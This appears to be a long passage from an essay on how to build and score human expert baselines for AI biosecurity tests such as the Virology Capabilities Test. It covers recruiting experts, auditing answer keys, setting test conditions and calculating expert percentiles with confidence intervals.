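The rule prevents the worst problem, which is people answering questions whose answers they already know. But someone who has written several multi-select questions under SecureBio's guidance still knows how the false statements tend to be constructed, and that could raise the score a little. SciPredict avoided this by recruiting a separate group to take the test, and OpenAI describes the 12 experts for TroubleshootingBench as independent. Recruiting a separate group only adds expense in a large subject like biology,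 but in a narrow subfield, the people who wrote the questions may be most of the people who could answer them.

As models improve, test-makers will probably need those same few people more often. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on the economics of AI testing, Esposito and Zhang (2026) reason that a question is most useful for telling strong models apart when its difficulty is close to their ability. They also assume that each further step in difficulty costs more than the last. If making a question of difficulty *θ* cost 100 × *θ*², for instance, moving from difficulty 1 to 2 would add 300 to the price, and moving from 2 to 3 would add 500.

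They assume the upward bend in their model rather than prove it. Their evidence on experts' pay comes from micro1, a company with a commercial interest in this kind of labour, so it deserves some caution. The assumption is still plausible for virology, and it applies to test-takers as well as question writers. A specialist who writes this year's hard questions can't take them, which removes one of the best candidates from the baseline.

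Few evaluators publish what they pay their experts, but Liu and colleagues do. They paid $200 for each finished task, with a limit of five hours. The 36 attempts, of which they scored 34 and discarded two as incomplete, took 175 hours in total. Each attempt therefore took a little under five hours, so the pay averaged about $41 an hour. McCaslin and colleagues' standard includes an invented example in which experts earn $200 an hour, plus up to $200 more for high scores.

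At those two rates, the 161 hours that one person might need to answer every VCT question would cost about $6,600 or $32,200. A full baseline with 36 people would cost roughly $240,000 to $1.2 million. A large AI company could afford this but most nonprofits could not, and persuading 36 virologists to spend a month on it would be harder than finding the money.

Security concerns shrink the pool further. Everyone who takes a hazard-knowledge test sees the questions, so each extra person makes it more likely that the questions could reach people with bad intentions, or websites whose text later ends up in a model's training data. SecureBio reduced this risk by keeping the most hazardous virology out of VCT. Matching questions to each expert's speciality also helps, because experts probably learn little that is dangerous from questions in their own field. Jaffe and Sherburn, whose tests concern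 AI research rather than biology, gave their experts only a high-level summary of the problem during the preparation period. Liu and colleagues left the prompt for their most sensitive task out of the paper, although 13 human participants must have had a version of it.

The law may also restrict who can take part. McCaslin and colleagues describe a fictional developer that skipped its expert baseline because the questions fell under American export controls. It would have had to recruit only people who legally count as "US persons", wait 6 to 12 months for approval in each technical area, and pay for extra security. McCaslin and colleagues expect legal constraints, high costs and safety risks to be the usual valid reasons for having no baseline. An American evaluator that went ahead under such rules would have to exclude foreign specialists, however good they were.

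### How many experts evaluators have tested

Published expert groups are small. The percentiles reported for AI models on VCT are consistent with a group of 36 people. AI Frontiers gives 53%, 67%, 75% and 89% for four of the models, which match 19, 24, 27 and 32 people out of 36. For o3, AI Frontiers gives 95% and Zhang and colleagues give 94%, and 34 out of 36 is 94.4%. SciPredict's percentages fit a group of 39 people, of whom 29 had doctorates, seven had master's degrees and three had bachelor's degrees.

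In the table, the VCT and SciPredict numbers are these estimates. The other figures come from OpenAI, Liu and colleagues, and Jaffe and Sherburn.

| Test | Who counted as an expert | How many took it |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Virologists with at least a year of graduate research, in their own subfield | About 36 |
| ProtocolQA, short answer | Scientists with PhDs | 19 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Biology PhDs with at least a year of laboratory work | 12, on 52 of the 156 questions |
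| ABC-Bench | Biology PhDs or equivalent who could program | 9 to 13 for each task |
| SciPredict | Mostly scientists with doctorates, matched by subdomain | About 39 |
| TasteVal | AI researchers with direct experience of the topic | 24, at least two for each task |

A group this small gives a noisy average. McCaslin and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 checklist by Wei and colleagues, say that evaluators should ideally calculate how many people they need before recruiting. In narrow subfields, that number may well be larger than the number of specialists who exist.

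### Who agrees to take part

Recruiting more experts reduces noise in a baseline, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when stronger or weaker experts are more likely to volunteer. In a hypothetical field of 300 virologists, 100 would average 30% on a test and the other 200 would average 20%, so the whole field would average 23.3%. If the stronger 100 enjoy this kind of test and are three times as likely to volunteer as the others, they make up 60% of the sample, and the baseline is 26%. If they are instead the busiest people in the field and a third as likely to volunteer, they make up a seventh of the sample, and the baseline is 21.4%.

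Recruitment probably makes a sample stronger than typical experts in some ways and weaker in others. People who volunteer may be unusually interested in AI or biosecurity, and may try harder than a random colleague would. Some may also be contractors who regularly work on AI tests and are used to odd question formats. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their novices had experience of evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. But $41 an hour is unlikely to attract many laboratory heads. A sample without them will miss some people with decades of experience, though it isn't necessarily weaker at troubleshooting, because professors often leave bench work to their students and postdocs.

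The recruitment channel also affects who takes part. Liu and colleagues monitored their participants through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, using its screenshot feature to check that nobody was using AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic hired participants for a trial on planning a biological attack, in groups of 8 to 10, through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor. Such platforms help test-makers reach people outside their own circle, but only those who want contract work.

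Availability seems to have shaped who took part in SciPredict. A third of the participants were in the United States, 17.9% in Argentina, 15.4% in the United Kingdom, 7.7% in Mexico and 5.1% in Colombia. The world's experts in these subjects are unlikely to be spread out in those proportions, though there is no reason to think that Argentine scientists are worse at predicting experiments. The developers did publish the breakdown, so readers can compare the group with the field.

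If the recruited experts are weaker than their field as a whole, models will surpass them too soon and developers may restrict useful models unnecessarily, whereas stronger experts would delay the warning. On a hazard-knowledge test, a false alarm is usually less harmful than a late warning, so an evaluator who can't avoid bias in recruiting might prefer a slightly weak group and report that it is weak.

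Survey researchers avoid most of these problems by sampling people at random from a known population. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with human cognitive abilities, want a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would report the percentage of these adults that a system outperforms on each of ten abilities, such as memory and reasoning. This suits their aim of finding out whether a system can do what people in general can do.

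A random sample of adults would be nearly useless as an upper reference point on a hazard-knowledge test. Most adults would probably do about as well on VCT as the untrained people in Zhang and colleagues' study did with only the web, so almost any model would land near the 100th percentile. A thousand randomly chosen adults would almost certainly not include a virologist. Such a sample can serve as a novice baseline, because it shows what an ordinary person can do without help. Randomly sampling experts would require a complete list of them, which nobody can write without first deciding who counts as an expert.

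Novices are much easier to find than experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had 153 participants, more than four times as many as the experts in VCT. The researchers advertised around Boston at universities, on social media and at community events, and accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. People in Greater Boston are unusually well educated, so this group probably wasn't typical.

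Many people fall between two weeks at the bench and a PhD with a year of laboratory work, including biology graduates, laboratory technicians and scientists trained in neighbouring fields, and neither the novice nor the expert baseline covers them. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the Hindustan Times that people with advanced biology degrees might gain more from AI models than complete novices do. If she is right, some of the people most worth testing are too experienced for the novice group and not specialised enough for the expert one.

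## Preparing the questions and conditions for the experts

Virologists average 22.1% on VCT, which means nearly four out of five of their answers disagree with the answer key. So much disagreement among specialists would normally cast doubt on the key, so an evaluator needs some reason to believe that the key is right and the virologists are wrong.

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) checks medical laboratories' work by sending them samples to analyse. According to CAP's *Proficiency Testing/External Quality Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*, it doesn't grade a case when fewer than 80% of the participants or referees agree on the correct response, because it considers it unreasonable to hold laboratories accountable for such cases.

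Few VCT questions would meet CAP's 80% agreement rule if the test-takers were the ones who had to agree. But CAP checks whether laboratories do routine work properly, while VCT's makers wanted questions that few people can answer. If 80% of virologists agreed on every answer, the test would mostly measure knowledge that any virologist could give an attacker.

The best reason to trust VCT's answer key is that contributors drew the questions from their own laboratory work. The contributor saw the experiment fail and presumably found out what fixed it, whereas the test-taker gets a short description and perhaps an image. The key can still be wrong, because a contributor who changed three things at once before getting a good result may credit the wrong one.

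### Four causes of a low expert score

Experts can score badly because the questions are hard or outside their narrow specialities, because some answer keys are ambiguous or wrong, or because the format is confusing. Test-makers want the questions to be hard, but the other causes make experts look less capable than they are, and so make a model look more dangerous than it is.

The invented baking question has an ambiguous key. It counts statement D, that fresh yeast could rescue the dough made with boiling water, as true. A professional baker might leave D unmarked because boiling water also cooks some of the flour and weakens the gluten, so the dough may never rise properly whatever anyone adds. She would get no credit, while a beginner who reasoned only that dead yeast needs replacing would get full marks. Adding "at least partly" to the statement would fix the ambiguity.

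Real tests have similar problems. BixBench is FutureHouse's test of whether AI agents can analyse biological data. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which describes a rival analysis system, includes a manual review of BixBench's questions. Some questions ask for results "across all comparisons", which could mean results that appear in every comparison or in at least one.

An evaluator can check for each cause separately.

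| Cause | Check | What the evaluator would see |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | Compare experts with novices | Experts do much better, though still badly |
| Narrow specialities | Compare reviewers from the exact subfield with reviewers from neighbouring ones | Reviewers from the subfield agree with one another and the key, and the others don't |
| Ambiguous or wrong keys | Have specialists answer without seeing the key | Specialists agree with one another and contradict the key |
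| Unfamiliar format | Ask strong experts to explain the answers they got wrong | Their explanations are right but their marks are wrong |

The comparison with novices is reassuring about the answer keys for SecureBio's tests. On VCT, the experts in Zhang and colleagues' study scored about four times as high as novices who could use only the web, and on HPCT about three times as high. If the keys were mostly noise, years of training wouldn't help anyone match them. But the comparison gives little evidence about whether the key to any individual question is right. If a quarter of VCT's keys were wrong and nobody ever matched them, experts would still outscore novices by about four to one.

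Having a second expert answer a question blind can catch individual errors. SecureBio's reviewers didn't know who had written each question, which protects against deference to a well-known colleague. Hiding the proposed answer is a separate precaution and probably a more important one, because people can easily talk themselves into an answer that someone else has already written down.

Blind answers to multi-select questions are best compared statement by statement. Under the earlier simplification, a virologist judges each statement correctly 74% of the time. If the answer key is right about a statement, two virologists working separately will both contradict it about 7% of the time (0.26 × 0.26). If the key is wrong, they will both contradict it about 55% of the time (0.74 × 0.74). They are therefore about eight times as likely to both contradict the key when it is wrong.

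Two virologists contradicting the answer key doesn't prove that the key is wrong. If the key is wrong about one statement in twenty, it would be wrong in only about 30% of the cases where two virologists both contradict it, and in about 55% of the cases where three all do. Someone with time to read the literature should check these statements before the test-maker changes the key. Virologists who trained in the same way may also share a mistake, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

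*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics tests, used a procedure that would also work for questions that strong virologists miss. Each auditor reviewed problems in their own subfield. They first checked whether the problem was well posed and the reference solution correct, then decided whether the model had made a mistake or the grader had wrongly rejected a correct answer. Under this procedure, if an expert judged everything correctly but forgot to mark a box, the miss would be recorded as a format problem rather than a gap in knowledge.

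### What audits of difficult questions have found

Nobody seems to have published an independent audit of VCT, HPCT or MBCT, and outsiders would struggle to do one because the answers are private. The best evidence on wrong answer keys in expert-level biology comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the broad and very hard test that Zhang and colleagues also used.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors in HLE's chemistry and biology questions when it tried its agents on them. In July 2025 it published an audit of the 321 text-only questions. A LessWrong post, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, quotes the audit's main finding that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicts 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 points. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) adds that the literature supported about half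 of the answers and that the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

The 29% figure may be too high, because FutureHouse used one of its own agents in the audit and a published paper that contradicts an answer can itself be wrong. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind HLE, later ran its own check and got 18%, according to an update to the LessWrong post. Its figure was 25% under a different way of counting disagreement among experts. Even 18% is a lot of wrong answers for a test that people cite as a measure of PhD-level knowledge.

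HLE's makers kept questions that leading models failed to answer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. Together, these practices tend to concentrate mistakes in the final set. Suppose contributors write 100 questions, 10 of them with wrong answer keys, and models can solve 80% of the other 90. Removing the solved questions leaves 18 sound ones and all 10 bad ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 10% to 36%.

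SecureBio's filter for VCT probably had a milder version of this effect. It removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, and non-experts would rarely match a wrong answer key. If they could answer 40% of the sound questions, the same 100 drafts would leave 54 sound questions and 10 bad ones, so about 16% would be bad. The real share depends on how many errors SecureBio's reviewers caught, which could be nearly all of them.

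Wrong answer keys spread at random wouldn't explain why o3 scored twice as high as the virologists. If 15% of VCT's keys were wrong and nobody matched them, the virologists would have scored about 26.0% on the questions with correct keys, and o3 about 51.5%. The ratio would be the same and the gap slightly wider. Wrong keys would favour a model only if it made the same mistakes as the question-writers. This could happen if both repeated a published misconception that working virologists know to be false, but it seems less likely for questions about bench experience than for questions about textbook facts.

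Models' scores also limit how much of VCT's answer key could be wrong. GPT-6 Astra matched 55.8% of the answers, far more than guessing could explain, so unless it had seen them, probably no more than about 44% are wrong. Counting every question on which at least one strong model matched the key would lower this limit further.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged each problem and answer, several AI models made eight attempts at each, and the researchers' own experts made the final decision. They accepted only 668 questions as released. Two independent teams repaired another 1,143, and 689 remained uncertain. The repairs included adding missing conditions and correcting notation, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers.

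Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose problem statement or answer had been faulty. Part of this gain may come from how the researchers corrected the test. Most of them work at Alibaba, which makes AI models, and they used models' answers as evidence when deciding which questions were faulty. The corrected answers could therefore lean towards those that models tend to give.

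If a virology test had an error rate like HLE's, correcting its answer key could change a model's score by more than the 5.5-point gap between AI-assisted novices and experts on VCT. After a correction, an evaluator has to rescore the model's answers and the experts' answers, which is possible only if someone saved them.

### Checking keys before and after the experts take the test

Some test-makers catch errors by making contributors show their work. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) required mathematicians to write out a solution for each question they contributed, although neither the models nor the other contributors saw it during testing. In several cases, writing the solution exposed a mistake in the question. The contributors later read one another's questions and the models' answers, and questions that no model had solved went back to their authors. A virologist could similarly write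 down why each statement is true or false and how they know.

Another approach is to create errors deliberately, so that the right answer is known. For *LabCompiler* (2026), a system that turns imperfect laboratory protocols into instructions for people and machines, researchers inserted defects into protocols. Five reviewers with doctorates and about three to five years of laboratory experience then checked 20% of the questions for each type of error. They looked at whether the correction restored a sensible protocol and whether anything else had changed by accident. Planting errors is much more reliable than asking what went wrong in someone's experiment two years ago, but it is open to Ho and Berg's objection that planted errors may not resemble real ones. A protocol may also have several good repairs, and the reference correction in *LabCompiler* is only one of them.

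The most convincing way to check an answer is to do the experiment. Cai says that SecureBio has tested some of the AI-generated protocols from ABC-Bench in a laboratory. Doing this for hundreds of troubleshooting questions would be slow and expensive, and some would require growing dangerous viruses. An evaluator could still do it for the few harmless questions on which experts disagree most.

Audits that start from wrong answers have their own bias. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, researchers ran 21 models on 380 questions, then reviewed those that almost every model or almost no model had answered correctly. They removed two questions and sent 19 back for revision. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, researchers reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found that two of the 25 multiple-choice questions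 on one high-school exam had wrong answer keys.

These reviews take few resources and are clearly worth doing. But correcting errors only in the questions that models get wrong will mostly raise the models' scores, and correcting them only in the questions that experts get wrong will mostly raise the expert baseline. To avoid favouring either side, the evaluator should have reviewers check both sets of missed questions and a random sample of the rest, without telling them who gave which answer. The people who audited *BioEVAL* belonged to the consortium that wrote it and may have known who wrote each question.

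### How a model can score well without the knowledge

Even if the answer key is perfect, a model can gain marks from how the questions are worded. In the baking question, both true statements contain a hedge ("probably" and "could"), but only one of the three false ones does. Someone who knew nothing about yeast and marked every hedged statement as true would judge four of the five correctly. Models train on huge numbers of exam questions and may have learned many such patterns, whereas a virologist who last took a multiple-choice exam ten years ago probably pays attention only to the virology.

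Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found a version of this in older language tests. AI systems could use accidental correlations between training and test questions to give the expected answer without clear evidence for it, which people couldn't do. Those systems had trained on questions from the same source as the test. That isn't supposed to happen with VCT, so the AI advantage is probably smaller there.

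One way to test whether a model can answer without the scenario is to give it only the statements. If it scores well above chance, it is using either general knowledge or clues in the wording, and a reviewer can usually tell which by reading the questions it got right. Test-makers can then rewrite the statements whose wording reveals the answer. All-or-nothing scoring also helps, because a model gets no credit for using a clue to identify just one false statement.

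A model could also have memorised the answers to any test that is online, because companies train models on enormous amounts of web text. SecureBio therefore keeps its tests private, and Jaffe and Sherburn don't release their tasks. Errors in an answer key can help detect memorisation. If a model repeatedly gives answers from the key that experts have shown to be wrong, it was probably trained on the key, because it would be unlikely to make the same mistakes by reasoning.

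Human test-takers can find leaked questions as well. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found HLE and LAB-Bench questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting HLE data early, but continued with LAB-Bench and asked participants not to look at the answers. This casts some doubt on the finding that novices with AI beat the best model alone on HLE, 27.8% to 21.1%. The study used 18 HLE questions, so 27.8% is five correct answers. If just two of those five came from leaked answers, the novices would otherwise have scored below the model.

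### Time, tools and pay

Once the questions are ready, the evaluator has to decide how long experts get and which resources they can use. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study could spend up to 90 minutes on each VCT, HPCT or MBCT question, three to six times as long as the experts had. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint, so many probably used less time.

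The comparison favoured the novices, who had more time. This hardly matters for novices with only the web, because their scores stayed almost flat over time and ended up far below the experts'. It matters more for novices with AI, whose scores on HPCT and some other tests kept improving as they worked. They beat the experts on VCT by only 5.5 points, and if the experts had also had 90 minutes, the gap might have closed or reversed. We can't tell from the novices' results, because extra time is more useful to experts, who know what to look for. A small test giving a few of the virologists 90 minutes on some of their questions would settle it.

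The time limit also depends on the claim the comparison is meant to support. A busy colleague would give someone about 15 to 30 minutes of help with a problem, so that limit suits a comparison between a model and a helpful adviser. A virologist whose own experiment had failed would spend days reading and running controls, so a model that beats virologists limited to 30 minutes may not beat one working that way.

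The experts also couldn't ask colleagues for help. This rule means the baseline measures individuals, and it makes cheating harder, because a colleague might have got the answer from an AI model. But it also takes away one of the experts' best ways to solve a problem, since people in a laboratory usually get past this sort of problem by asking a colleague. SecureBio describes tacit knowledge as residing in "lab meetings and hallway conversations".

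Jaffe and Sherburn came closest to giving people and models identical conditions. Both planned experiments under the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one chip and 120 hours overall. The same AI coding agent carried out the experiments for both, and the researchers didn't tell it whether it was working for a person or a model. But the best model's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the human experts', so a comparison at equal cost would probably have favoured the model more.

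Low pay can make people careless. Declerck and colleagues found that pay for the human baselines in a popular set of language tests ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, with some rates undeclared. They suspect that the $3.60 rate helps to explain why AI systems beat people so easily on one reading test. On another test, with undeclared pay, people got 18.2% of yes-or-no judgements wrong. The tests differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that pay was the cause, but it probably made some difference.

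Zhang and colleagues paid participants $28 an hour for written tasks, or $42 for a question that took the full 90 minutes, and $50 an hour for coding tasks. Most participants doing written tasks got no bonus for correct answers. This was a sensible way to discourage cheating, but it also gave them less reason to keep working on a difficult question. A bonus would fix this but make secret use of AI more tempting, so it makes sense only if somebody is watching the participants.

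Practice questions are the easiest improvement to make. In six of the language tests that Declerck and colleagues reviewed, workers first answered 30 practice questions, and only those who did at least as well as the typical worker went on to the real test. A dozen harmless questions in the same format would teach virologists that they get no credit if they miss one correct box. But the evaluator shouldn't screen virologists based on their practice scores, because dropping those who do badly would leave good test-takers rather than typical experts.

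Experts may also change how hard they work because they know what the test is for. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two reactions among people in a trial who know they don't have AI access. Some become discouraged and try less, and others work harder to prove they can match people with AI. Either reaction could skew an expert baseline. A virologist who has read that models beat virologists may put in little effort, or may work unusually hard out of professional pride. To limit these effects, the evaluator can describe the session as a test of the questions, provided the consent form doesn't mislead anyone.

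### Poor conditions on either side

Poor testing conditions make a model look better against experts if they affect the experts, and worse if they affect the model. Suppose that under good conditions experts would score 30% and a model 35%. If the experts are rushed or bored, they may score 22%, and the model's lead grows from 5 points to 13. If the experts do their best but the evaluator prompts the model badly, it may score 27% and appear to be below expert level. If both problems occur, the errors happen to cancel and the measured lead is 5 points again.

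McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers of a model report often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's knowledge, the evaluator's prompting, or active safeguards. Under their standard, developers should report the exact model version, the active safeguards, the prompting methods, how human performance was elicited, and how the human test differed from the model's.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison somewhat disadvantages the models. The models got each multi-select question in a single prompt without worked examples, whereas people could spend half an hour or more on it and look things up. On the long virology design exercise, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts. The researchers scored refusals as zero, so the models' average on that exercise understates their knowledge.

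In hazard-knowledge tests, prompting the model badly is more worrying than running the expert session badly, because it leads evaluators to underestimate the danger rather than overestimate it. Evaluators also usually have more control over how the model is tested. They can try several prompts in an afternoon, but they would learn little from retesting the same virologists, who would remember the questions.

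### Keeping AI out of the expert group

An expert baseline is supposed to show what people can do without AI models, but it is becoming hard to find people who work without them, or to get people to do so. Google now puts AI summaries above its search results, so a virologist who looks something up there gets help from an AI model without asking for it. Scientists who use a chatbot every day may also open one out of habit.

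If some experts secretly use AI, the baseline rises and the tested model looks safer. Suppose virologists score 22% unaided and 50% with a good model, and they use one for a fifth of their answers. The baseline becomes 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 50 = 27.6%. A new model that scores 25% would then seem to be below expert level, even though it outscores unaided experts.

Zhang and colleagues tried to keep AI out of their web-only condition with Google's "Web" tab, logged messages and mostly in-person work. They also gave each test a code name so that participants couldn't search for its real name. They acknowledge that someone could have used a model elsewhere. The "Web" tab also doesn't remove web pages written by AI.

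Experts are harder to supervise than these novices were. They are busy and scattered across countries, so they are likely to work at home with a phone beside them. Liu and colleagues' freelancers had software that took screenshots, but it can't capture what happens on a second device. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends direct observation of people in laboratory studies, partly for safety. For a written test, the equivalent would be a supervised room or a video call, with access only to a fixed library of papers and reference sites. That would keep AI out but also take away the search tools that experts normally use, which would probably lower their scores.

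Experts can use AI for some tasks without spoiling a baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn let their human experts use the AI coding agent but not get AI help with designing experiments or interpreting the results, since those were the skills they wanted to measure. An evaluator testing virology troubleshooting could reasonably let experts use AI to translate a paper from Chinese, provided the rules explicitly allow it and the tool can't answer questions about the paper.

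No rule can remove what experts have already learned from AI models. A virologist who has discussed failed experiments with a chatbot for two years may know things she would otherwise have learned from colleagues, or she may have lost some of the habit of solving problems alone. The first effect would raise her score and the second would lower it, and nobody seems to have measured either in virologists. SecureBio collected VCT's baseline before the test's release in April 2025, so later AI use can't have affected it. An evaluator who collects a new baseline should record the date and ask each expert how often they use AI in their work.

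## Calculating whether a model is above the experts

On VCT, o3 scored 43.8% and the virologists averaged 22.1%. These scores show that o3 did better, but not that it was twice as skilled. They also come from different sets of questions, and an evaluator could have chosen a human standard other than the average individual.

### From statements to scores

Under all-or-nothing scoring, if someone judges each statement correctly with probability *a*, and mistakes are independent, their expected score on questions with *k* statements is

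score = a^k

The table shows the formula's results for questions with four, five and ten statements. The shortest questions in SecureBio's tests have four statements and the longest have ten, while the baking question has five.

| Accuracy per statement | 4 statements | 5 statements | 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (blind guessing) | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 74% | 30.0% | 22.2% | 4.9% |
| 85% | 52.2% | 44.4% | 19.7% |

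With five statements per question, someone who gets 85% of statements right scores twice as high as someone who gets 74% right, which is roughly the gap between o3 and the virologists. The ratio would be 1.7 with four statements and 4 with ten. A test-maker could therefore make a model look two or four times as good as the experts just by changing the number of statements.

This is only an illustration, and the independence assumption matters a lot. A virologist who has seen a particular failure before will probably judge every statement about it correctly, and one who hasn't may be guessing at most of them. In the extreme case, a person either knows a five-statement question completely or guesses blindly. Someone who scores 22% then knows about 19% of the questions, and someone who scores 44% knows about 42%, so doubling the score means knowing about twice as much.

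Statement-by-statement results would show which picture is closer to the truth. If mistakes are independent, an expert who scores 22% has to change about 1.3 marks per question, on average, to reach the right answer. If experts either know or guess, the average is about 2.0. Zhang and colleagues counted marks this way for their novices. On all three of SecureBio's multi-select tests, the novices with AI models were closer to the right answer than the novices without them at every half-hourly checkpoint, so that finding doesn't depend on the strict scoring rule. If evaluators published the same count for experts and models, readers could check whether the gap between them depends on that rule.

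### Scoring the model on each expert's questions

o3's 43.8% covers all 322 questions, but the virologists' 22.1% covers only questions in the areas each person declared as a speciality. If specialists cluster around common techniques, and questions about common techniques are easier, the virologists had an easier test and the real gap is wider than it looks. If their specialities happen to contain the harder questions, the gap is narrower.

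Older language tests had a milder form of this problem. Tedeschi and colleagues point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) that people answered only 100 questions from each of several tasks in SuperGLUE, a popular set of language tests, while the AI systems answered every question. For one task, the 100 questions were just 3% of the test. Those samples were random, unlike the questions in a virologist's speciality, so they should have been about as hard as the full test on average.

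The solution is to score the model separately on each expert's matched subset, meaning the questions that this expert answered. The expert percentile is then the share of experts whom the model outscores, with ties counting as half:

expert percentile = 100 × (wins + ½ × ties) / number of experts

Here is an invented example with five experts.

| Expert | Questions answered | Expert's score | Model's score on the same questions | Result for the model |
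|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10% | 45% | Win |
| B | 20 | 25% | 40% | Win |
| C | 10 | 30% | 30% | Tie |
| D | 20 | 35% | 55% | Win |
| E | 10 | 50% | 40% | Loss |

The model has three wins and a tie, so its expert percentile is 100 × 3.5 / 5 = 70%. Without the half point for the tie it would be 60%, and with a full point it would be 80%.

Ties are common when experts answer few questions. Suppose a model and the experts all have a 22% chance of answering each question correctly. On subsets of ten questions, the model would tie with about 22% of the experts and strictly outscore only 39%. An evaluator who counted ties as losses would report that the model was below most of the experts, even though it is equally good. On a hazard-knowledge test, underestimating a model is the worse error. Counting each tie as half a win gives the correct result of 50%.

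The averages in the example also depend on whether the evaluator weights experts or questions equally. The experts average 30% by the first method and 27.5% by the second (22 right answers out of 80), while the model averages 42% and 43.8% on the same subsets. Either method is fine, as long as the evaluator uses the same one for the experts and the model and says which.

Refusals complicate the comparison further. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on HPCT and MBCT, yet scored higher on the questions they answered than a newer pre-release model. If a model refuses 35% of a test and gets 60% of the rest right, its score is 39% with refusals counted as wrong, 60% with refusals left out, and 74% with refusals counted as correct. If it refuses 90%, the three scores are 6%, 60% and 96%, a range so wide that it gives almost no information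 about what the model knows.

An evaluator who leaves the questions a model refused out of its score should leave them out of the experts' scores too, because they may be harder or easier than the others. That works when the model refuses only a few questions. If it refuses 90% of them, an expert who answered ten is left with about one, and the expert percentile is mostly noise. In that case, it's better to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

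### How the number of questions changes the percentile

The expert percentile sounds like a fact about the model and the experts, but it also depends on how many questions each expert answered.

Suppose every virologist has a 22% chance of getting any question right, and a model has a 44% chance. If each virologist answers ten questions and the model answers the same ten once, the model will on average outscore about 80% of them, tie with 11% and lose to 9%. With 30 questions, it will outscore about 96%, even though nobody's skill has changed, because lucky virologists and unlucky model runs affect the ranking less often on a longer test.

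Averaging the model's score over several runs has a similar effect. If the model took each ten-question subset ten times, with an independent 44% chance of answering correctly each time, its average would usually be close to 44% and it would outscore about 93% of the virologists instead of 80%. Real models tend to give similar answers each time, so the true effect is probably smaller. But two evaluators with the same model, experts and questions could publish noticeably different percentiles if one ran the model once and the other ran it ten times.

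Short subsets generally push the expert percentile towards 50%, because luck lets the weaker side win more often. So they don't explain why o3's percentile on VCT was so high, and may have lowered it. They can also hide the advantage of a model that is moderately better than the experts, which is the case where an evaluator most needs the test to work.

### The 2025 percentiles and their margins

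SecureBio and AI Frontiers published expert percentiles for six models when VCT came out. These are now out of date, since the current leaders score well above all six models, but they are still the best published example of the method. All six percentages, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's 81%, are consistent with a comparison against 36 virologists, so the table gives the implied number of virologists each model outscored.

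| Model | Score on all of VCT | Expert percentile | Wins out of 36 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 53% | 19 | 35% to 70% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 67% | 24 | 49% to 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 75% | 27 | 58% to 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% | 29 | 64% to 92% |
| o1 | – | 89% | 32 | 74% to 97% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% or 95% | 34 | 81% to 99% |

The two published percentiles for o3 both mean 34 wins.

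The intervals come from treating each virologist as a separate win or loss, like 36 tosses of a biased coin. For o3, any true share between about 81% and 99% could plausibly have produced 34 wins. This range supports the claim that o3 outscored the large majority of virologists like these, but not that it ranked exactly in the top 6%.

The intervals also weaken SecureBio's claim that Gemini 1.5 Pro was already ahead of the median virologist in February 2024. Its 24 wins out of 36 are only just enough to suggest that it was better than the typical virologist, and the lower end of its interval is slightly below 50%. A stronger model might have been the first to pass the median virologist a few months later. There is little doubt that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ahead.

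Percentiles are also a poor way to compare strong models. o3 outscored only two more virologists than o1 did, and the two models' intervals overlap almost entirely. Raw scores on all 322 questions separate models better because they don't depend on the few people at the top of a small group. A percentile can't rise above 100%, so it stops showing a model's progress soon after the model passes the best expert.

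### Resampling experts and questions

The coin-toss interval is probably too narrow, because the virologists' results aren't fully independent. For example, if three virologists in the same subfield answered the same ten questions, and the model happened to know those ten unusually well, it would beat all three through the same piece of luck.

A better method is to resample both the experts and the questions, which statisticians call bootstrapping. The evaluator treats the people and questions in the study as a stand-in for all the people and questions that might have been in it, and uses a computer to repeat the study many times:

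1. Draw 36 virologists at random from the original 36, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 322 questions from the original 322 in the same way.
3. Rescore each drawn virologist, and the model, on the drawn questions that this virologist answered. A question that came up twice counts twice.
4. Recalculate the expert percentile, or the gap between the average scores.
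5. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

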